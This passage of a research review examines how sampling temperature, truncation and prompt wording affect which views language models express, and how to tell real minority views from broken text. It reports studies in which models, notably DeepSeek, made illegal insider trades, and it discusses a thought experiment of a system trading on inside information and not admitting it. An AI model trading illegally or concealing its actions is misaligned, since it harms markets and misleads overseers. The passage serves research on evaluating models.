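| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B | about 0 | about 0 | 0 |

DeepSeek almost always obeyed the law at a temperature of 0 but broke it about half the time at 0.6. Testing only at 0 would have given a badly misleading picture of its behavior at an ordinary setting. This supports the rival hypothesis that cautious sampling can hide a position, although the outcome here is an action rather than an opinion.

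DeepSeek's rate fell again above a temperature of 0.6, which suggests that the decision depended on several earlier choices in the text. If it had depended on a single choice between two tokens, raising the temperature would have moved the rate steadily towards 50%. Some of the decline may be noise, because repeated batches of 300 runs at the same temperature differed by 3 to 10 points.

The experiment can't show how a truncation threshold would have affected the outcome, because top-p never changed. If one token decided the outcome, a top-p of 0.9 would not remove an option that DeepSeek picked half the time. A threshold could matter more if the illegal trade resulted from many small choices, some of which began with unlikely words.

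Rewording the prompt had a larger effect than changing the temperature in all three models that responded to both. In a fourth model, Llama 3.3 70B, the rate ranged from 0% with some company names to 88.7% with others. The researchers tried more rewordings than temperatures, so rewording had more chances to produce an extreme result, but differences of 50 to 90 points are too large to come from that alone.

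Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never traded illegally in 27,000 reworded runs. Libert and colleagues point out that these models may have a firm disposition against insider trading or may have learned to recognise this published scenario. Either way, top-p truncation does not explain the refusals, because top-p was already 1 in the temperature test and the models still refused at every temperature.

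The same researchers therefore wrote three new dilemmas in which both choices were defensible, and tested nine recent models at a temperature of 0.7. In one dilemma, a customer of a financial service asks what it does with their data, and the model must either answer directly or follow its instructions to link to the privacy policy. Given the same prompt repeatedly, six of the nine models chose each option about half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always answered directly, while Kimi K2.6 followed the instructions 85% to 90% of the time.

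Some tuned models therefore give both answers to a moral dilemma under ordinary sampling. A wider threshold would add little to the choices of the six divided models, because users who sampled a few answers would already see both. Even here, paraphrasing could matter more than chance. At one severity level in one dilemma, two paraphrases gave rates 99 percentage points apart for the same model.

### Missing views and missing knowledge

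The prompting experiments suggest that a model that never criticises a book or never offers a religious reply probably has the knowledge to do so, if the view is widely held. In the Community Alignment study, models that rarely produced traditional replies produced them much more often after a one-sentence instruction. Training data also support this. Majer and colleagues estimate that a web collection used to train the OLMo models contains about 150,000 Goodreads reviews, although it includes under 1% of the reviews of the books they could match.

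Hayati, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?*, tested more directly whether a model can argue both sides. They gave GPT-4 statements about social norms and claims from an online debate forum, and asked for as many opinions as possible for and against each one. For "It's good to be a hard worker", GPT-4 wrote that hard work builds resilience, but also that it causes burnout and takes time from family.

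To count distinct opinions, the researchers grouped them by the considerations behind them, such as productivity or health. They compared GPT-4 with crowdworkers who wrote opinions on both sides of the same statements:

| Statements | Side | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms | Agree | 9.2 | 8.1 |
| Social norms | Disagree | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Online debates | Agree | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| Online debates | Disagree | 11.0 | 8.3 |

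GPT-4's considerations fell into somewhat fewer groups than people's did, but it gave many on both sides. Hayati and colleagues found that it usually produced more variety than one person but less than two or more people together. GPT-4 also did the grouping, and human checkers agreed with about 81% of its groups.

These results suggest that when a common view is missing from a model's ordinary answers, the model can probably express it but gives it a low probability under the usual prompt. They don't show the same for rare views, which may be missing from a model's lists as well as from its default answers. Even when the prompt asked for diverse values, 40% of the Community Alignment sets had no traditional reply.

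A model's ability to argue for a view does not make a wider threshold more useful, because even removing the threshold only returns the view to its probability under the original prompt. Changing the prompt changes the text that the model continues, and so the probability of every later token.

### Whether prompted variety is only a performance

A sceptic might object that a model told to produce different values is only playing a role, so prompted variety shows what the model can imitate and not what positions it holds. The design of the prompt can add to this problem. Hayati and colleagues usually showed the model an example with five opinions on each side, so it produced balanced lists partly because it was following the example.

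There is also evidence that the variety a model produces by role-playing different people can be shallow. When given personas, Gemini 2.5 mentioned 98% of the aspects of a book that people raised but covered only 34% of their perspectives, and Majer and colleagues call such diversity "merely performative". Kuric and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's simulated users gave varied answers, but these included complaints about loading speeds on a still image and praise for icons that did not exist.

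How much this matters depends on why someone wants the variety. An annotator choosing between a religious and a secular reply needs two good replies, and it makes little difference whether the model would have offered both unprompted. The risk is that the religious reply is a caricature no believer would want. The Community Alignment training results don't rule this out, because they were judged by a model, and people who hold a view are better placed to judge whether a reply represents it well.

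The objection is much stronger for a researcher who wants to know how a model answers the public. Most users ask a plain question, so they won't see a view that appears only on request. Repeated sampling with a loose threshold at a temperature of 1 has an advantage over prompting, because it shows how often each view appears in answers to the question as asked. Raising the temperature above 1 removes that advantage, because it distorts those frequencies.

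## Telling a real minority view from broken text

Some rare answers from a permissive sampler state a position that few people hold, and others appear only because the sampler picked a nonsensical token. Both kinds can be equally probable, so a researcher who finds one odd answer among hundreds can't tell from its rarity alone which kind it is.

### Truncation as desmoothing

Hewitt and colleagues, who pictured the tail as a thin layer spread over the true distribution of language, write a model's next-token distribution as a mixture:

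P(x) = λ P\*(x) + (1 − λ) Q(x)

P\* is the true distribution, or how often each token follows the preceding text in human writing. Q is a smoothing distribution that gives every token a roughly equal probability, and λ is the weight given to P\*. The support of P\* is the set of tokens with a true probability above zero. In this theory, truncation is "desmoothing", an attempt to recover the support and discard all other tokens.

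A small example shows why probability can't always separate the two. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and λ is 0.8, so that smoothing adds about 0.000004 to each token. A model has written "The death penalty is", and two of the possible next tokens are:

| Next token | True probability | Smoothing probability | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| merciful | 0.0000025 | 0.00002 | 0.000006 |
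| a stray fragment | 0 | 0.00003 | 0.000006 |

"Merciful" could begin a real argument, perhaps that death is kinder than decades in a cell. One writer in 400,000 would use it here, while no writer would use the fragment. The model gives the word and the fragment the same probability, so a truncation rule has no basis for keeping one and dropping the other.

By the same numbers, less extreme minority views should be easier to tell from broken text. If smoothing stays close to even, it can't raise a token's probability much above 0.0006%, so a word with a probability of 0.1% must be real. Nucleus sampling at 0.95 can remove words with probabilities of nearly 5%.

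Even in this idealised theory, a threshold high enough to exclude all noise could also exclude real words. Hewitt and colleagues point out that no rule that discards anything can guarantee to keep every real word, because a real word's true probability can be arbitrarily close to zero.

Real errors may also be less even than the theory assumes. One source of error is that a model computes tens of thousands of logits from a much shorter list of numbers, so it can't represent every pattern of probabilities. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves that if a model never underestimates the logarithm of a token's probability by more than δ, it never overestimates a probability by more than 1 − exp(−δ). If δ is 0.01, that limit is about 1%, so a threshold of 1% would guarantee that every sampled token is real. But it would also delete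 a real view that depends on a word with a probability of 0.5%.

Finlayson and colleagues add that any threshold that removes a bad token also removes every good token ranked below it. Their alternative uses the model's output weights to identify tokens that must have a nonzero true probability, so it can keep an unlikely word and drop a more likely mistake. In pilot tests it beat ordinary thresholds when decoding was close to greedy. Finding rare opinions requires more varied sampling, so the finished answers are still the main evidence for whether an unusual response is a real minority view.

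### Coherence checks and the perplexity cut-off

A study can start by checking whether each answer makes sense and addresses the question. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026), a study of personas in creative writing, has a model judge mark a response invalid if it is nonsense, a refusal, off topic, a mere restatement of the request or too garbled for any answer to be recovered. The judge does not reject responses for dullness, brevity or a strong character voice. A study of stances could use these criteria, but it would need a separate label for refusals. The judge would also need to look for contradictions, since a fluent answer can address the question and still support both sides.

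Wu and colleagues used an automatic check in their book-review study. They discarded every review with a perplexity above 20. The table gives the share of reviews that passed, for a plain request:

| Model and temperature | Top-p 0.90 | Top-p 0.95 | Top-p 0.98 | Top-p 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat, 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-2-chat, 1.0 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
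| Llama-2-chat, 1.5 | 99.4% | 93.0% | 74.3% | 51.2% |
| Vicuna, 0.5 | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Vicuna, 1.0 | 96.1% | 95.1% | 94.2% | 93.5% |
| Vicuna, 1.5 | 87.1% | 83.5% | 76.6% | 68.0% |

At a temperature of 1, removing truncation lowered the share of valid text by 0.2 percentage points for Llama-2-chat and 2.6 for Vicuna. By this measure, broken text was a serious obstacle to widening the threshold at a temperature of 1.5 but not at 1. GPT-4's share did not fall at a temperature of 1.2 without truncation. The prompt also mattered. When the models wrote as celebrities at a temperature of 1.5 without truncation, Llama-2-chat's share fell further, to 39.4%, but Vicuna's rose to 76.7%.

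To check the cut-off, Wu and colleagues read a sample of reviews at different levels of perplexity. They published four extracts from rejected reviews. All four are tangled, but each clearly praises its book. One, with a perplexity between 35 and 40, calls *The Little Paris Bookshop* an astounding success. A review can therefore express a clear opinion even when its grammar is badly broken. The extracts give no sign that the filter was removing criticism, though four are far too few to rule that out. They also don't show how much broken text passed the filter.

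A more basic weakness of perplexity is that it averages over the whole answer. A cut-off of 20 corresponds to an average surprisal of about 3 nats per token. Suppose a 100-token answer averages 1 nat per token, for a perplexity of 2.7. Replacing one token with a stray word that had a one-in-a-million probability raises the perplexity only to 3.1, so the answer still passes easily, even if the stray word reversed its verdict. An answer that is mildly surprising throughout, at 3.1 nats per token, has a perplexity of 22 and fails. It could be nonsense, but it could also be dialect or an argument that few people make.

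### What quality filters remove

The best evidence that such filters remove unusual but legitimate writing comes from cleaning training data. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a large collection of web pages whose developers had removed any page containing a blocklisted word. This filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English.

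Newer filters have similar problems. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality, and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English. However, they selected the texts with an error-prone classifier. In C4, human annotators found features of African American Language in fewer than a third of the texts that the classifier gave a probability above 0.8. Some of the gap in removal rates may therefore reflect other differences between the two sets of texts.

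*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) applied ten filters to websites whose creators had described themselves. A filter based on perplexity under a model of Wikipedia ranked topics much as an English-detection program did (rank correlation 0.86). The pages that scored as least English included many lists of product names, so these filters seem to respond partly to a page's format.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) measured how steering a model away from toxic language changed its perplexity on harmless text. With one method, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on White-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities with words like "gay" or "Muslim". If two such texts started at a perplexity of 8, they would end at about 17 and 34, and a cut-off of 20 would remove only the second. The models are old, but the result shows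 that which groups' text looks broken can depend on the model used to score it.

None of these studies compared stances, so the idea that a perplexity filter would also remove unpopular positions is an inference. A researcher could test it by running the filter on answers that people wrote for and against the death penalty and comparing the rejection rates. Suppose 10% of answers supported executions, and the filter removed those answers at the rate the C4 blocklist removed African American English, and the rest at the rate it removed White-aligned English. Support among the remaining answers would then be 6.4%.

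Truncation can introduce a similar bias before there is any answer to inspect. Hewitt and colleagues warn that moving probability away from the least likely words risks making a model unable to discuss topics and names that are already rare. They also think it is very hard to tell which kinds of text a sampler rules out.

### Recurrence across fresh samples

If an odd answer reflects a real tendency, the same position should appear again in fresh samples. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked models 175 questions, 20 times each. A judge model then sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. Leading OpenAI and Anthropic models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 that earlier researchers had trained on insecure code was much less consistent, giving five incompatible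 identities when asked to describe itself 20 times.

Graham and colleagues wanted questions with one clear reading and an obvious or high-stakes answer, to rule out two innocent causes of disagreement. One is ambiguity, where different samples read the question differently. The other is indifference, where a model has no preference but has to choose anyway. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4o had to choose which country's citizens to save. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. An odd stance that recurs on a forced choice should therefore be retested with a neutral option before anyone counts it as a view.

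Recurrence is a poor test for very rare views. If a model takes a position once in 1,000 answers, 20 fresh samples will miss it 98% of the time. Mistakes can also recur, because a junk token with a probability of 0.1% at a particular step will return as often as a real word with the same probability. It helps to look for the same position in different words, with reasons that fit it, since a stray fragment is unlikely to produce that repeatedly.

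Keeping only the most common answer would remove real minority views along with broken text. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) warns that this kind of selection systematically discards minority answers without any sign that it has done so. In that study, the selection changed little, but only because the model's samples were already so similar.

### Rewording the question and asking for a defence

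If a model expresses the same view under several paraphrases of a question, the view is less likely to be an accident of one prompt. If the view disappears, that is only weak evidence against it, because even a common answer may change with the wording. In the Reddit and insider-trading experiments, rewording changed the models' decisions more than repeated sampling or temperature did. A paraphrase can also create the view it was meant to test, for instance by mentioning victims' families.

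Asking the model to defend the odd answer is an even weaker test, because models can argue for almost anything. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), GPT-4o and three other models wrote rationales both for and against the same answers to commonsense questions. Annotators found GPT-4o's rationales the most convincing. Models usually know the arguments for executions, so a good defence of them is little evidence that the model supports them.

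Models may also defend a choice they never made. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had fifteen models choose the better of two chatbot replies and give reasons, then calmly told them that they had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six 4% to 33% of the time. When the models had first chosen without giving reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Models accepted the false claim more often when their original preference was weak, as it may well be when a model gives a rare answer to a contested question.

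Showing a model its own answer creates the opposite problem. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model tended to stick with an earlier answer if it could see the answer and believed it was its own. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. A fairer test would therefore present the odd answer in a new conversation as someone else's and ask whether the model agrees.

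A model's own report may help show whether it meant to use a particular word. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) forced Claude models to answer with a random word and then asked whether it was intentional. They usually called it an accident. But when Lindsey had added a representation of the word to the model's earlier internal activity, Claude Opus 4.1 more often said it had intended the word and invented an explanation for it. This suggests that the model's answer depended partly on its earlier internal state, so a denial carries some information. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable. A stray token from a sampler also differs from a word inserted by an experimenter, because the model itself gave the token some probability.

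### A match to views that people hold

A researcher can also ask whether anyone holds the position, which applies the idea of validity to a single answer. Wu and Bodhwani argue that anyone claiming that people hold a position has to say which people. They also note that a wide spread of answers may reflect either disagreement among people or uncertainty that no human group shares.

A rare view can fail this test because the human sample is too small. If one person in 1,000 holds it, a sample of 500 people has only a 39% chance of including anyone who does. Automatic matching can make this worse. Majer and colleagues analyzed book reviews with a method that groups similar sentences and leaves out those that fit no group, so a remark that only one reader made may never count as a perspective. Yang and colleagues found that models fell furthest behind people in covering the most unusual human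 responses. Those responses are also the hardest to represent in a reference set.

Broken text can also match a real human view, because most contested questions have two popular answers and an accidental reversal usually produces one that millions of people hold. A researcher therefore has to compare the reasons as well as the verdict to tell whether the answer expresses that view.

### Three answers put through the tests

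Suppose that a permissive sampler returns these three invented answers to "Should the state execute murderers?" among hundreds that oppose executions:

- **Family's choice:** "Only if the victim's family asks for it. They suffered the wrong, so they should decide between death and mercy."
- **Contradiction:** "The state must never take a life, because every life has equal worth. It should therefore execute murderers without delay."
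- **Stray word:** "Courts convict innocent people, and nobody can undo an execution. The state should therefore keep the death penalty."

In the third answer, the model gave "abolish" a probability of 0.998 after "therefore", and "keep" 0.001. The likely results are:

| Test | Family's choice | Contradiction | Stray word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent and on topic | Passes | Fails only if the judge compares the sentences | Fails only if the judge compares reasons and verdict |
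| Perplexity below 20 | Probably passes | Probably passes | Probably passes |
| Recurs in fresh samples | Yes, in other words, if the sample is large enough | The contradiction may recur, but with either verdict | Support may recur, but with reasons that fit it |
| Survives paraphrase | Perhaps | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| The model can defend it | Yes | Yes, by choosing one side | Yes, with new reasons |
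| Matches a human view | Depends on the group surveyed | Each half does, but not the whole | The verdict does, but not the argument |

The family's-choice answer is the best candidate for a minority view, though a survey with only "for" and "against" as options couldn't record it. The contradictory answer should be counted as having no stance. A classifier that used only its last sentence would label it as support for executions and wrongly count it as a new opinion.

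The stray-word answer is the hardest to classify, because it has a clear verdict and contains no nonsense. Restarting it after "therefore" would nearly always produce "abolish", but most restarts would also replace a real minority word at a fork. The reasons before the verdict are better evidence, because they all support abolition. Reasons after it are less useful. If the answer had gone on to say that some murders deserve death, the model would have written that after "keep" was already in the text. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, warns that such an explanation may justify a choice already made and reveal nothing about what caused it.

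### Whether one answer in a thousand is the model's view

Suppose a coherent answer in favour of executions passes every test but appears only once in 1,000 samples, drawn at a temperature of 1 without truncation. That count is weak evidence of the answer's frequency, because it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.003% to 0.6%.

Shkolnikov would object to calling the one supporting answer the model's preference. The paper defines "selection misattribution" as the mistake of treating a sampled output as something the model preferred when another output scored higher. In one thought experiment, coin flips decide whether a system trades on inside information and whether it admits this. A quarter of the time, it makes the illegal trade and doesn't admit it, although nothing in the system aims to deceive anyone. By the same reasoning, the 999 opposing answers and the one supporting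 answer came from the same prompt and the same model state, and sampling produced the difference between them.

This argument rules out calling the rare answer a preference, but the answer is still evidence about the model. The sampler could draw the supporting words only because the model gave them some probability. A model that supported executions in 40% of its answers would also usually score the opposing word higher at a single deciding step, but dismissing the 40% as chance would be misleading.

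Another reason for caution is that, as Graham and colleagues argue, a goal or persona can be attributed to a model only if the model holds it stably across samples. Opposition to executions that appears in 99.9% of answers is stable enough by this standard, but a view that appears in 0.1% is not. If a model is evenly split between two positions, neither counts as its view, and reporting the split would be more accurate.

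In *Beyond One Output* (2026), practitioners said that a single output could give a misleading impression of a model. One had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times to find rare behaviours.

The safest claim about the rare answer is that the model can express the view and did so in one of 1,000 answers under the stated settings. This can matter even if the model doesn't hold the view in any stronger sense. If the true rate is 0.1% and a million people ask the question, about 1,000 of them will read an argument for executions, and most won't be able to tell how unusual it was.
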